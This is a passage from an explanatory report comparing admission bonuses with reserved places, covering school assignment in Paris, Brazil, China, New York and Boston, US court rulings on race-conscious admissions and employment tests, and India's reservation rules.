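In 2021 the city replaced the four districts with a separate list for each middle-school catchment area, on which five lycées within 25 minutes' travel have top priority. At the same time, it introduced a second social bonus, based on the middle school a pupil attends rather than the pupil's own family. The government gives each school an index of social position, calculated from parents' occupations. Pupils from schools below the national average got 1,200 points, those from schools between the national and Paris averages got 600, and the rest got none. Target shares for low-income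 pupils, higher at the more advantaged lycées, replaced the old quotas.

| Period | Advantage for individual low-income pupils | Bonus for the pupil's middle school | Area with priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2016 | 300 points, with up to 600 for marks | None | One of four districts |
| 2017–2020 | A quota at each lycée | None | One of four districts |
| 2021–2025 | A target share at each lycée | 0, 600 or 1,200 points, with up to 9,600 for marks | Five nearby lycées |
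| 2026 | A target share at each lycée | 0, 400, 800 or 1,200 points | Five nearby lycées |

Location still comes first. A pupil gets 32,640 points for a lycée in the top-priority area, 17,760 for one a little further away and 16,800 for any other. The 14,880-point gap between the first two is larger than the most a pupil can get from marks and social bonuses combined. The gap between the second and third is only 960 points, so the full school bonus can outweigh it.

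Charousset and Grenet (2024), in *La réforme d'Affelnet-lycée à Paris*, measure segregation as the share of all the variation between pupils that lies between schools. It is 0 if every lycée has the same average and 1 if all the pupils within each lycée are alike. They calculate it once for social position and once for exam results:

| Year | Social, Paris | Social, rest of France | Academic, Paris | Academic, rest of France |
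|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.171 | 0.093 | 0.435 | 0.085 |
| 2019 | 0.111 | 0.093 | 0.413 | 0.090 |
| 2022 | 0.068 | 0.089 | 0.290 | 0.084 |
| 2023 | 0.056 | 0.092 | 0.253 | 0.085 |

Social segregation halved in four years while it barely changed elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the reform as a whole worked, but the new areas and the new bonus were introduced together. To separate their effects, Charousset and Grenet reran the 2021 and 2022 assignments without the bonus. They attribute between half and two-thirds of the improvement to the new areas and the rest to the bonus. The rerun assumes that families would have made the same choices without the bonus, but some might have listed other lycées.

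The think tank Fondapol called the improvement misleading, noting that segregation started low, at 0.111 on a scale that runs to 1. It proposed measuring "mixing" instead, defined as 1 minus the index, which rose only 5% by 2022, from 0.889 to 0.932. Charousset and Grenet reply that the 39% fall in the original index over the same period has a clear meaning, because it shows that the distribution of pupils moved 39% of the way to a random one. Two other standard indices fell by 35% and 27%.

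Counting pupils avoids the argument about scales. In 2019, 26% of pupils entered a lycée where pupils' average social position was within about six points of the city's average of 126, compared with 51% in 2023.

Julien Grenet, one of the evaluators, works under an agreement with the education authority and chaired the committee that monitors the reform, so the evaluation is not entirely independent. But the results come from administrative records, and the comparison with other regions needs few assumptions.

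Critics also expected families to leave for private schools, which take no part in Affelnet. Between 400 and 500 pupils a year moved from a public middle school to a private lycée, about as many as before the reform, and between 600 and 700 moved the other way. Charousset and Grenet caution that two years are too few for a firm conclusion. The count also does not include any families who chose a private middle school because of the reform.

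Henri-IV and Louis-le-Grand, two of the most prestigious lycées in France, chose pupils based on their school records until 2022, when they joined Affelnet. Their share of low-income pupils doubled within a year. Among the Parisians they admitted, the share from very advantaged families fell from 84% to 70%, according to Le Figaro's *Pap Ndiaye piégé par ses attaques contre l'école privée* (2023). IPP's *Can social inclusivity be reconciled with academic excellence?* found no decline in the academic standard of those admitted.

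### Paris in 2026

Paris has kept the same structure for 2026 but added a step to the school bonus, which Académie de Paris' *Campagne Affelnet 2nde GT* (2026) describes as a more gradual way to take social background into account. Pupils now get 1,200 points if their middle school is below the national average for social position, 800 if it is between the national average and the average for public schools in Paris, and 400 if it is between the Paris public average and the average for all Paris schools, public and private.

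Even with smaller steps, schools with almost the same index can get different bonuses. In the official list of bonuses, the middle school Jules Verne has an index of 106.0 and its pupils get 1,200 points, while Jean-Baptiste Clément has an index of 106.8 and its pupils get 800. A sliding scale like the one Gale and Marian propose would give these two schools almost the same bonus.

The bonus steps are also large relative to marks. The 2026 formula again rescales marks to a standard deviation of 10 in each of seven subject areas, then multiplies French and maths by five and the other five areas by four. A pupil one standard deviation above average in every area therefore leads an average pupil by 300 points, which is less than one step of the bonus. Unless the authority applies a further multiplier, the bonus counts for more than its official description suggests, because that description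 ranks marks above social criteria.

Low-income pupils also get a 600-point bonus, and each lycée sets aside places for them according to its target. The targets published by the Académie de Paris range from 15% to 30%. Eighteen of the 40 lycées, including Turgot, have a target of 30%.

In 2025, 99.1% of pupils got a place in the first round and 90.9% got one of their first three choices, over ten percentage points more than in 2020. In 2023, 77% of low-income pupils got their first choice, compared with 60% of other pupils. In 2020, before the reform, the figures were 62% and 49%.

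According to the Académie de Paris, the marks of the last pupil admitted fell at every lycée when the reform began. This cannot mean that the pupils as a whole were weaker, because the city places almost everyone, and a pupil who no longer gets into one lycée goes to another. At a single selective school, the same fall would suggest a weaker intake. If the policy does harm, it would have to be by reducing how much pupils learn. The Académie reports that exam results at the end of lycée in 2025 were as good as the year before or better, but this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reform.

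### Brazil: from points to places

From 2005, the University of Campinas, a state university near São Paulo, added 30 points to the entrance scores of applicants from public schools, and another 10 if they were also Black, mixed-race or indigenous. Scores were scaled to a standard deviation of 100, so the full 40 points were worth 0.4 standard deviations, a modest bonus compared with the one in Paris. A bonus of this size helps applicants who are already close to the cut-off, but not those further down. The university later voted for racial quotas, which took effect with the 2019 intake.

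A 2012 law requires Brazil's federal universities to reserve half the places in every degree course for applicants from public schools. Half of these reserved places go to applicants from families below an income limit. In both the low-income half and the other half, the share of places for Black, mixed-race and indigenous applicants must at least match these groups' share of the state's population. For example, if these groups make up 60% of a state's population, a course with 80 places reserves 40, 20 of them for low-income applicants, and at least 12 places in each set of 20 go to these groups. In 2016, a further division for applicants with disabilities brought the number of separate categories to nine, including open admission.

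Because these quotas are for combinations of characteristics, a small course has very few places for each category. A course with 20 places has to divide ten reserved places among eight categories.

A 2023 law changed the order in which Brazil fills places. Applicants who qualify for a quota now compete for the open places first and take a reserved place only if they don't win an open one. As in the example with twelve applicants, this can give a group more places without reserving any more. The law also lowered the income limit from one and a half minimum wages per family member to one, which directs the low-income places to poorer applicants. The new rules took effect with the 2024 admissions round.

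Quota places depend on race as well as schooling, so false claims about race became a problem. A bonus based on race would create the same problem. Universities set up panels to judge whether applicants' appearance matches the race they declare, but critics call the panels subjective.

The number of public-school students at federal universities rose greatly under the law. But the law covered half of all places at every federal university, and the universities all phased it in over the same few years. Comparing its results with those at Campinas would mostly show the effect of the difference in size between the two policies.

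### China: a limited number of bonuses

Many Chinese cities combine bonuses with quotas. Each high school offers a bonus to pupils from particular middle schools, but only to a set number from each. In 2022 the bonus ranged from 20 points out of 800 in Tianjin to 50 out of 600 in Hangzhou and Zhengzhou. The limit on numbers prevents an outcome like Turgot's, and the limit on points keeps out pupils who score far below the cut-off. If the bonus were larger than the whole range of scores, the system would become an ordinary reserve.

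Choosing who gets the bonus is the difficult part. In *Who gets the bonus?*, Dur and colleagues compare two methods. Under early selection, each middle school names the recipients before the exam. Under automatic selection, the bonus goes to each middle school's highest-scoring applicants. In 2022, five of the 16 cities they list still used early selection, including Wuhan and Tianjin. Hu and Zhang, whose survey covers 2023, report that all the major cities have abandoned it.

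Suppose Oak high school has two places and can give one pupil from North middle school a 10-point bonus. North's applicants score 90, 78 and 70, and a pupil from South middle school scores 85.

| Who gets the bonus | Adjusted score | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| North 70, named before the exam | 80 | North 90, South 85 |
| North 90, the highest scorer | 100 | North 90, South 85 |
| North 78, the best pupil who needs it | 88 | North 90, North 78 |

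The first two methods waste the bonus, because the same pupils would get in without it. Dur and colleagues propose the third, in which pupils are first considered by raw score and the bonus then goes only to those who miss the cut-off but would reach it with the bonus. Within deferred acceptance, this rule gives pupils no reason to misstate their preferences. The existing methods do give them a reason, partly because most of the cities count the bonus only at a pupil's first-choice school.

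The researchers estimated how much this matters using a large city's admission records from 2014, the last year it used early selection. They found at least 798 cases in which a bonus had gone to the wrong pupil, affecting 747 of 5,254 pupils. They also saw signs that some middle schools had coordinated their pupils' applications and bonuses to win more places at the best high schools. About 3.9% of pupils at top middle schools appeared to be involved, compared with fewer than 2% elsewhere.

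They then combined the records with a survey of pupils' true preferences and simulated the alternatives:

| Method | Share of available bonuses that got someone in | Effect compared with early selection |
|---|---|---|
| Early selection | Under 26% | |
| Automatic selection | Under 35% | Top middle schools win 0.9% to 4.5% fewer places at top high schools |
| Proposed rule | Over 95% | The weakest middle schools win 7.6% to 10.5% more |

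The city switched to automatic selection after 2014. By these estimates, the switch made the system more transparent but helped weaker middle schools very little.

The proposed rule does better partly because it has the effect of a larger policy. Giving bonuses to pupils who need them works here like filling reserved places after the open ones, so the same number of bonuses helps more pupils. A city that kept automatic selection could get some of this effect by offering more bonuses, but even more of them would then go to pupils who do not need them. The simulation also covers only one city and one year, and it relies on estimates of what pupils would have chosen under other rules.

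### New York's Discovery programme

New York reserves places at its specialized high schools for disadvantaged pupils who score just below the cut-off on the admission test. These pupils attend a three-week summer course, and each school then decides whom to admit. Nearly everyone who attends gets in. In 2018 the most competitive school, Stuyvesant, admitted every participant.

The city first matches all pupils to the open places. In a second round, it matches disadvantaged pupils who got no place to the reserved ones. Faenza, Gupta and Zhang (2022), in *Discovering Opportunities in New York City's Discovery Program*, show that this can put lower-scoring pupils at better schools than higher-scoring ones. Suppose Oak and Elm have two places each, and everyone prefers Oak. Three disadvantaged pupils score 90, 80 and 75, and two others score 95 and 85. In the second row of the table, one place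 at each school is reserved.

| Procedure | Oak | Elm | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserved places | 95, 90 | 85, 80 | 75 |
| Discovery | 95, 80 | 90, 75 | 85 |

The programme admits the pupil with 75, as intended. But the pupil with 90 drops from Oak to Elm, while the pupil with 80 goes to Oak. If the pupil with 90 had scored 84 instead, they would have missed the open places and then won the reserved place at Oak.

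Faenza and colleagues looked for this pattern in the city's records for 12 school years, from 2005–06 to 2016–17. Each year they found about 950 cases, affecting about 650 pupils, in which a disadvantaged pupil preferred a school that had admitted a lower-scoring disadvantaged pupil. Roughly the 500 highest-scoring disadvantaged pupils ended up at schools they liked less than the ones they would have got in a match with no reserved places. Those ranked from about 500 to 2,200 did better than they would have in that match.

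The researchers found no systematic sign that pupils had tried to exploit the rule. A pupil would have to predict the cut-offs quite precisely to gain by scoring lower, and a small mistake could leave them without any place.

Faenza and colleagues recommend filling open and reserved places in the same round. A disadvantaged pupil would try for an open place at their favourite school, then a reserved place there, before moving on to their next choice. In the example, the pupil with 90 would stay at Oak. Every disadvantaged pupil in the city's data would do at least as well under this procedure as under one that filled the reserved places first.

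One reason a city might want to keep the current programme is that it admits more disadvantaged pupils than either alternative with the same number of reserved places. Faenza and colleagues answer that the city can reserve more places, but that no change in the number reserved would put the pupils in the right order.

Their criticism depends on pupils caring more about the school than about the summer course, and the city does not ask pupils which matters more to them. This is plausible, since the course takes three weeks and high school takes four years, but some pupils might prefer an open place at Elm. The data end before New York expanded the programme to 20% of places in 2020. According to the researchers, the expansion brought in 1,350 more disadvantaged pupils. It probably also changed how many pupils the second round affects.

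### Boston's exam schools

Boston has three selective public schools that admit pupils partly by examination. Under a policy adopted in 2021, the city sorted neighbourhoods into eight tiers by social and economic conditions and gave each tier an equal share of the places. Chicago uses a similar system with four tiers. Within each tier, Boston gave 10 bonus points on a 100-point scale to pupils at schools with many low-income pupils, and 15 to pupils who were homeless, in foster care or living in public housing.

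The tiers decide how many places each kind of neighbourhood gets, and the bonus points affect only who gets the places within a tier. If every applicant in a tier had 10 extra points, their ranking would not change. The bonus matters most in a tier where only some applicants have it, because a pupil with 91 points and the school bonus ranks ahead of one with a perfect 100 and no bonus. If enough pupils in the tier have the bonus, the cut-off can rise above 100, and then a pupil without it cannot get in even with perfect marks.

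As in Paris, the bonus in Boston was the wrong size, but only within individual tiers. A bonus that suits a poor tier may be far too large for a rich one, because fewer disadvantaged pupils live there and the cut-off is closer to the maximum score. Boston has since revised both the tiers and the points.

### Form, size and calibration

Turgot's intake is the clearest effect of using a bonus instead of a quota, but the size of the bonus also contributed. Any bonus lets the number of low-income pupils at a school rise with the number who apply. The rise was so extreme because 300 points outweighed almost any difference in marks. With a 30-point bonus, low-income applicants would still have had to compete with everyone else on marks. A quota would have ended the priority once the reserved places were full, even if the city had badly misjudged the number of points.

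Across Paris as a whole, the choice between a bonus and a quota seems to have mattered less. Social segregation between the public lycées fell by more than a third between 2002 and 2012, before the city had any quotas. A later study, using a different index, found that segregation was 35% lower in 2019 than in 2007. The studies also cover different years, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the improvement came under the bonus and that the quotas preserved it. The larger fall after 2021 was due more to the new priority areas than to either the bonus or the quotas.

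The wasted bonuses in China and the misplaced pupils in New York result from the procedures used there, not from bonuses or quotas in general. Changing the size of the bonuses or quotas would not fix these problems. A Chinese city could instead give its bonuses to the pupils who need them, and New York could fill all its places in one round. Brazil has already made a similar change to the order in which it fills places.

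Boston's difficulty with high-scoring tiers and the steps in the Paris school bonus are both calibration problems. Campinas and the federal universities differ mainly in the size of the intervention. Giving 30 or 40 points to applicants near the cut-off is a much smaller intervention than reserving half of all places.

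## How does United States law treat the two?

American courts have judged racial preferences in admissions partly by their form. The Supreme Court ruled out reserved places in 1978, automatic points in 2003 and the use of race as a factor in its own right in 2023. Judges have disagreed about why the form should matter, since a quota and a flat bonus can select the same people. Since 2023 the dispute has moved to quotas and bonuses based on income, neighbourhood or school attended, and to whether an admitting school may choose them for their racial effects.

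Under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, a public school or university that classifies people by race must pass "strict scrutiny", which means showing that it has a compelling purpose and that its method closely fits that purpose. If it classifies them by income or address, it usually needs only a rational reason. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies much the same rule on race to private schools and universities that take federal money.

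### Sixteen places at Davis

In the early 1970s the medical school of the University of California at Davis admitted 100 students a year and reserved 16 places for disadvantaged applicants from minority groups. According to the opinions in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), a separate committee rated these applicants, and nobody ranked them against the rest. From 1971 to 1974 the regular process admitted seven Black and Mexican American students, and the special programme admitted 51.

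Allan Bakke, a white applicant, scored 468 out of 500 in 1973. He applied late, when the school was no longer taking regular applicants with scores below 470. Four of the reserved places were still empty, but the school did not consider him for them. It rejected him again the next year.

Four justices would have upheld the programme. Four others found that it violated the Civil Rights Act and left open whether a university could ever consider race. Justice Lewis Powell cast the deciding votes to strike down the reserved places and admit Bakke, but also to let universities treat race as one factor among many.

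Powell objected that minority applicants could compete for all 100 places and white applicants for only 84. He preferred Harvard College's approach, in which race could be a "plus" in an applicant's file but everyone competed for every place. He also accepted that the weight given to a quality could change from year to year with the mix of students. This resembles an adaptive priority, except that Harvard published no schedule.

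Justice William Brennan, writing for the four justices who would have upheld the programme, saw no constitutional difference between the two methods. He argued that a school favouring minority applicants has to decide how much to favour them, which depends on how many it hopes to admit. It could add a set number of points, expected to admit roughly that many students, or set aside that many places. Powell replied that Davis openly excluded people by race, and that courts should presume a university using race as one factor was not secretly running a quota.

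Brennan was right that a quota and a bonus can admit the same people, at least when a school can predict its applicants' scores. That does not refute Powell's distinction, which concerned the places an applicant may compete for. But it does show that the right to compete can make little difference, since Davis would have rejected the same applicants under a bonus that matched its quota.

### Twenty points at Michigan

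According to the opinions in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), published by FindLaw, admissions staff at the University of Michigan's main undergraduate college in 1995 and 1996 looked up each applicant's grades and test scores in tables that gave different instructions for minority and other applicants. Until 1998, the college also reserved "protected seats" for several groups, including minority applicants and athletes.

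In 1998 the college replaced the tables with a scale of 150 points, on which 100 points generally meant admission. The university itself said this "changed only the mechanics, not the substance" of how it considered race. The main values were:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Academic factors in total | up to 110 |
| Under-represented minority, disadvantaged or mainly minority high school, or recruited athlete | 20 |
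| Michigan resident | 10 |
| Resident of an under-represented Michigan county | 6 |
| Leadership and service | up to 5 |
| Child of a former student | 4 |
| Outstanding essay | up to 3 |

An applicant could get the 20 points for any one of the qualities in the second row. The bonus was a fifth of the points needed for admission and less than a seventh of the full scale. A minority applicant or an athlete therefore needed only 80 points from everything else.

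A federal trial judge followed Powell's distinction, rejecting the protected seats as equivalent to a quota but upholding the points. The Supreme Court then struck down the points too, by six votes to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that an applicant whose artistic talent rivalled Picasso's could get at most five points, while every minority applicant got 20 without any individual review of what that person would contribute. He found that, in practice, the bonus decided the outcome for nearly every minimally qualified minority applicant. The university argued that it had too many applications to judge each one individually, but the Court held that this did not justify the points.

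On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the Court upheld the admissions policy of Michigan's law school by five votes to four. According to Dale's *The University of Michigan Affirmative Action Cases*, the Court ruled that the educational benefits of diversity justified the school's efforts to enrol a "critical mass" of minority students. O'Connor (2003) explained in *Gratz v. Bollinger* that she voted for the law school's policy because it considered each applicant's background and what it would add to the class, and against the college's because it gave the same bonus to everyone in the group.

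Individual review can admit different applicants than a flat bonus would. A flat bonus keeps the order of applicants within a group, but an admissions officer might prefer a Black applicant from a poor neighbourhood to a Black applicant with better marks whose parent is a doctor. A quota filled by score would not reproduce that choice. The distinction between *Gratz* and *Grutter* was therefore one of substance, although reserving 16 places and adding an equivalent number of points differ largely in name.

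### Did the rule reward concealment?

Individual review also allowed the law school to avoid stating how much race counted. Brennan had already complained in *Bakke* that Harvard did not disclose the size of its preference, while Davis, which lost, had published a number. In *Gratz*, Justice David Souter argued that any "plus" must have some value, and that the college had only written its value down. He warned against a system in which "the winners are the ones who hide the ball" and praised Michigan's frankness.

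Souter made the same complaint about guaranteeing university places to the top students at every high school, an alternative that Texas and some other states used and the federal government had recommended. Because many schools had mostly Black or mostly Hispanic pupils, these guarantees raised minority enrolment without mentioning race. Souter considered them lawful, but less honest than points and just as race-conscious.

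Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg predicted that colleges forbidden to use points would get similar numbers through "winks, nods, and disguises", such as encouraging applicants to mention their cultural traditions in essays. Rehnquist called this remarkable because, he wrote, she assumed that universities would break the law and proposed changing the Constitution to suit them.

His reply answers Ginsburg's prediction better than it answers Souter's argument. Souter was comparing two ways of giving a preference that was lawful at the time, and a university was legally safer using the one outsiders could not measure. The Court could say that individual review was fairer to each applicant, but applicants could not check whether it had taken place.

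### What the 2023 ruling ended

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) made most of this argument obsolete. The Court ruled against both Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which had used the kind of individual review that *Grutter* allowed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts could not measure goals such as training future leaders, that a preference for some applicants necessarily counted against others, and that the programmes had no clear end point. A university may no longer give an applicant an advantage for race itself, whether through reserved places, points or an admissions officer's judgement. The Court did not decide the question for military academies.

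An applicant may still write about how race has affected their life, and a university may give credit for qualities the essay shows, such as determination in the face of discrimination. But the university may not use essays to restore the old racial preference. This rule is hard to enforce because an admissions officer who reads such an essay also learns the applicant's race.

The ruling also left in place quotas and bonuses based on income, neighbourhood or school. Brennan had argued in 1978 that these were poor substitutes for race. He noted that at least 71% of recent medical school applicants from families with incomes below $10,000 were white (Justia text), so a preference for poor applicants would mostly help white ones. Ellison and Pathak's estimates for Chicago, discussed earlier, suggest that neighbourhood is also a poor substitute. A school that mainly wants racial diversity therefore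 has a reason to look for measures that track race closely, and lawsuits have followed.

The federal government has read the 2023 ruling broadly. In a February 2025 letter, the Department of Education told schools that they could not use proxies for race, for example by dropping an admission test to achieve racial balance. A federal judge set the letter aside in August 2025. In a July 2025 memorandum, the Justice Department warned recipients of federal money against targeting areas or institutions mainly because of their racial composition. Such guidance can influence which schools the government investigates, but it doesn't bind the courts.

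### Intent and effect

A challenger who wants a court to apply strict scrutiny to a race-neutral policy generally has to prove both discriminatory intent and discriminatory effect. Intent means that the school adopted the policy at least partly because of its effect on a racial group, and not merely in spite of it. Under *Arlington Heights*, a 1977 housing case, judges look for evidence of intent in the policy's history, the events leading up to its adoption, departures from normal procedure and statements by the officials responsible. Effect means that the policy weighs more heavily on one race than another.

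Courts disagree about how to measure a policy's effect on a racial group. In *Coalition for TJ* (2023), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, reviewed new admissions rules at Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia. The rules reserved places for each middle school and gave credit for disadvantages such as low family income. Asian American students' share of offers fell from about 73% to 54.4%. The court found no unlawful effect because that share was still 5.8 percentage points higher than their share of applicants, which was 48.6%.

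The First Circuit reached a similar result the same year, in a case about a Boston exam school plan that predated the one with eight tiers. According to *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Roper, Kieser and colleagues, 2026), the trial judge had found that three of the seven school committee members harboured some racial animus. The challengers still lost because they could not show the required effect, since White and Asian American students held more than their share of places under the plan.

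Two other appeals courts have not required a group to fall below such a benchmark. In 2024 the Second Circuit ruled on New York's Discovery programme, after the city had expanded the programme's reserved places and changed who could apply for them. The number of Asian American students admitted rose in some years, but the new rules made some Asian American students ineligible for a fifth of the places. The court held that a policy meant to exclude people by race is not lawful just because the group's total does not fall. In 2026 the Third Circuit took a similar view of new admission rules in Philadelphia.

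The choice of test can decide a case. Suppose groups A and B in the earlier example were racial groups, and the school reserved places by neighbourhood to admit fewer members of B. Group B makes up two-thirds of the applicants and would win five of the six places from a single list. If the policy cut this to four, B's share of places would equal its share of applicants, and the school would win under the Fourth Circuit's test. If the policy cut it to three, B's share of places would fall below its share of applicants, and a court could go on to consider intent.

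### The Montgomery County case

The Supreme Court declined to review the Virginia and Boston rulings in 2024. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (KSL, 2026, *US Supreme Court to hear Maryland case involving race in school admissions*). Walsh (2026, *Can Public Schools Try to Boost Diversity?*) describes the case as part of a continuing series of challenges to race-neutral admission methods.

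The county had changed its rules in 2017, after consultants reported that Black and Hispanic pupils were under-represented. It began comparing each pupil's test score with those of pupils at schools with similar poverty levels, a method called local norming. It also considered whether a pupil had able classmates at their local school. At one of the four schools, Asian American pupils' share of invitations fell from 45.6% in the three years before the change to 31.5% in the three years after.

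In 2020, when the pandemic prevented the county from giving its usual test in person, it introduced a lottery. To enter, pupils must meet several requirements, including a score at or above the 85th percentile among pupils at schools with similar levels of poverty. According to Roper and colleagues, this meant that pupils at the schools with the least poverty had to reach the 93rd percentile for the whole district in mathematics, while those at the schools with the most poverty had to reach only the 60th.

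Roper and colleagues, who represent the parents suing the county, say that local norming in effect gives bonus points to pupils at poorer schools. Local norming could equally be called a quota, because taking the top 15% of each group of schools gives every group a proportional share of those who pass the test requirement, but the choice of description does not affect the legal question.

The trial judge dismissed the challenge to the lottery in 2022, finding neither an unlawful effect nor a plausible claim of intent. In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal in an unpublished opinion, which is not binding in later cases. The court relied on the test from the Virginia case, as shown in the copy of the opinion reproduced by the parents' group that brought the suit (Association for Education Fairness, 2026). The Supreme Court will decide whether challengers must show that a racial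 group did worse than its share of the applicant pool, according to its docket for *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026).

The parents argue that the Constitution protects individuals, not racial groups. They say a child rejected because of race has suffered discrimination, however many other children of that race got in. They also argue that the applicant-pool test encourages the racial balancing the Court has forbidden, because a school board could set a racial target, reach it through a stand-in for race, and use the balance as its defence. Justice Samuel Alito had raised the same concern when the Court declined to hear the Virginia case, writing that officials could discriminate freely against any group that continued to outperform the others.

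In *Brief in Opposition*, Barley, Sagar and McKay (2026) reply for the school board that even the courts the parents rely on require proof of both intent and effect. Asian American pupils' share of admissions exceeded their share of applicants at all four schools. In the lottery's first year, their share of admissions rose at two schools and fell at two. The board also argues that the Fourth Circuit's Virginia ruling held only that a one-year drop was not enough evidence by itself, and did not set a rigid benchmark.

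The board's strongest argument concerns intent. Most of the officials who created the lottery had not taken part in adopting the 2017 rules, and the parents cite no remarks about race by any of them. The board also cites *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), a challenge to the government's decision to end Haitians' protection from deportation. The Supreme Court found that the challengers were unlikely to prove a racial motive, despite disparaging remarks by officials, because the government had a strong race-neutral explanation. But the pandemic explains the loss of the old test better than it explains local norming, which the county had introduced in 2017 and kept in a new form.

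Asian American organizations are on both sides. The Asian American Coalition for Education filed a brief supporting the parents, while Asian Americans Advancing Justice-AAJC's *Motion to Dismiss Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board* defends the changes as a race-neutral way to promote equal opportunity.

Neither side has an ideal way to measure effect. The applicant-pool test can miss real discrimination, because a group whose applicants score higher would get more places under a fair selection by score than its share of the pool would suggest. Comparing results with those of earlier years treats the old rule as the correct one, and small programmes' results vary from year to year by chance. The pool also depends on who counts as an applicant. Montgomery County, for example, now screens all its pupils, not only those whose parents apply. In March 2026 a federal judge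 in Boston compared admissions with the city's whole school-age population rather than the applicant pool.

The parents' main brief is due by 10 December 2026 and the county's by 19 January 2027, so a ruling is likely by the summer of 2027.

### What each outcome would mean

If the Court keeps the applicant-pool test, schools will have wide freedom to use quotas and bonuses based on income or neighbourhood. They could choose these policies with racial results in mind, provided that no racial group's share of admissions fell below its share of applicants. A small adjustment would be safer than a large one, whatever its purpose.

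If the Court rejects the test, such policies will still be lawful, but more cases will depend on why a school adopted them. A school that wanted more low-income pupils for their own sake would have a good defence, but one that tried several neighbourhood formulas and picked the one with the best racial balance would have created evidence against itself. Chicago could be vulnerable to a challenge because it adopted its tiers to replace racial quotas. A school that lost on both intent and effect would face strict scrutiny, and since 2023 it could no longer expect racial diversity to be a sufficient justification.

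Courts might also again treat reserving places differently from adding points. In the New York case, the challengers could point to pupils who were ineligible for a fifth of the places. A bonus leaves every pupil eligible for every place, so it might be harder to show that it harmed a particular pupil, even if it admitted the same people as a quota would. The Court could avoid this difficulty by asking who would have been admitted without the policy.

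### Tests for jobs

Employers face a more explicit rule. In the 1980s the United States Employment Service converted scores on the GATB job-aptitude test into percentiles within racial groups before referring candidates to employers. Critics called this "race-norming", and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under the Act, employers selecting people for jobs or promotions may not adjust test scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

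The ban covers both bonuses and quotas filled by test score. Congress closed to employers a route that *Bakke* had left open to universities, for which awarding points seemed legally safer than reserving places until *Gratz*. Employment law had earlier allowed reserved places more readily. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court let a private employer temporarily reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers. That programme chose people by seniority, not by test, and the reasoning of the 2023 ruling makes it uncertain whether the Court would approve it today.

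Courts have allowed some practices that resemble score adjustment. In 2001 the Seventh Circuit let Chicago's fire department treat candidates with similar scores as equal, because this "banding" applied to everyone. In 2016 the Fourth Circuit considered an FBI fitness test that required 30 press-ups from men and 14 from women. It held that an employer may set different physical standards for men and women if they are equally hard for each sex to meet.

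Many technical methods for reducing disparity in hiring algorithms add points for some groups or set a separate cut-off for each group. If an algorithm's score counts as the result of an employment test, an employer that used these methods for race or sex would probably violate the 1991 ban. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) found that companies selling these tools often instead check a model for gaps between groups, remove the inputs that contribute most to them, and test it again. All applicants then face the same formula and cut-off.

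Legal scholars see more room for using race when building a model than when scoring a candidate. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, concludes that the law permits some race-aware design. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that many steps to remove bias from a model are not preferences and need no special justification. For example, an employer might use data on race to discover that a model penalizes an irrelevant trait, then correct the model for every applicant. Courts have not yet settled which of these steps are legal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a promotion test after seeing its racial results, so changing a model before scoring anyone is probably legally safer than changing it afterwards.

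The law therefore pushes employers towards changing the weights in the formula. If the original formula already predicted performance as well as possible, this lowers quality more than a bonus or quota would, as explained earlier. Removing an input that was never relevant to the job does not lower quality.

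## How do courts in India, Brazil and Europe treat the two?

Between 1978 and 2003, American universities had good reason to think that adding points was legally safer than reserving places. Courts elsewhere have ruled differently. India's Constitution expressly allows reserved places, and Indian courts have struck down several schemes that added marks instead. Brazil's Supreme Court has upheld racial quotas. The European Union's highest court accepts some preferences for women in hiring, but not automatic ones.

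### Reserved places in India

In 1951 India's Supreme Court struck down an order in Madras that divided college places among castes and religious communities. Parliament amended the Constitution the same year to let states make special provision for "socially and educationally backward" classes and for the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, officially listed groups with a long history of exclusion. The Constitution had allowed reserved government posts for backward classes from the start. Since 1976 the Court has generally treated such reservations as a way of achieving equality rather than an exception to it.

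Vertical reservations divide places into separate blocks by social category. Jha, in *JNUSU moves Delhi High Court alleging shortfall in SC/ST, PwD reservations*, gives the required shares at one central university as 15% for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes, 27% for other backward classes and 10% for "economically weaker sections", meaning poorer people outside the other categories. With 200 places, those shares would reserve 30, 15, 54 and 20, leaving 81 open. The horizontal reservations described earlier cut across these blocks, so a 5% share for people with disabilities means ten of the same 200 places. A disabled applicant from a Scheduled Caste who doesn't win an open place takes one of the 30 reserved for Scheduled Castes.

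India's Supreme Court settled many of the modern rules in *Indra Sawhney v. Union of India* (1992). In 1990 the government had decided to reserve 27% of central government posts for other backward classes. The commission behind the plan estimated that these classes made up 52% of the population. It proposed only 27% because existing reservations already took 22.5% and earlier rulings indicated that total reservations should not exceed half.

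A majority of the nine judges upheld the 27%, provided the government excluded the better-off members of these classes, known as the "creamy layer". The Court struck down a further 10% for poor people outside the reserved groups. It also held that vertical reservations should not exceed 50% except in extraordinary situations, such as for remote communities cut off from national life. The majority reasoned that a power to make special provision must be balanced against everyone's right to equal opportunity.

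The ceiling limits only the number of reserved places, and members of the reserved groups can also win open places, which India fills first. An employer with 100 posts could reserve 50, fill ten of the open ones with members of those groups, and so employ 60 members in total without breaching the limit.

Several governments have tried to go further:

- Tamil Nadu reserves 69% of places. In 1994 Parliament added the state's law to a constitutional list meant to shield laws from challenge.
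- Maharashtra created a separate reservation for the Maratha community, which took the state's total above 50%. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2021, finding no extraordinary situation.
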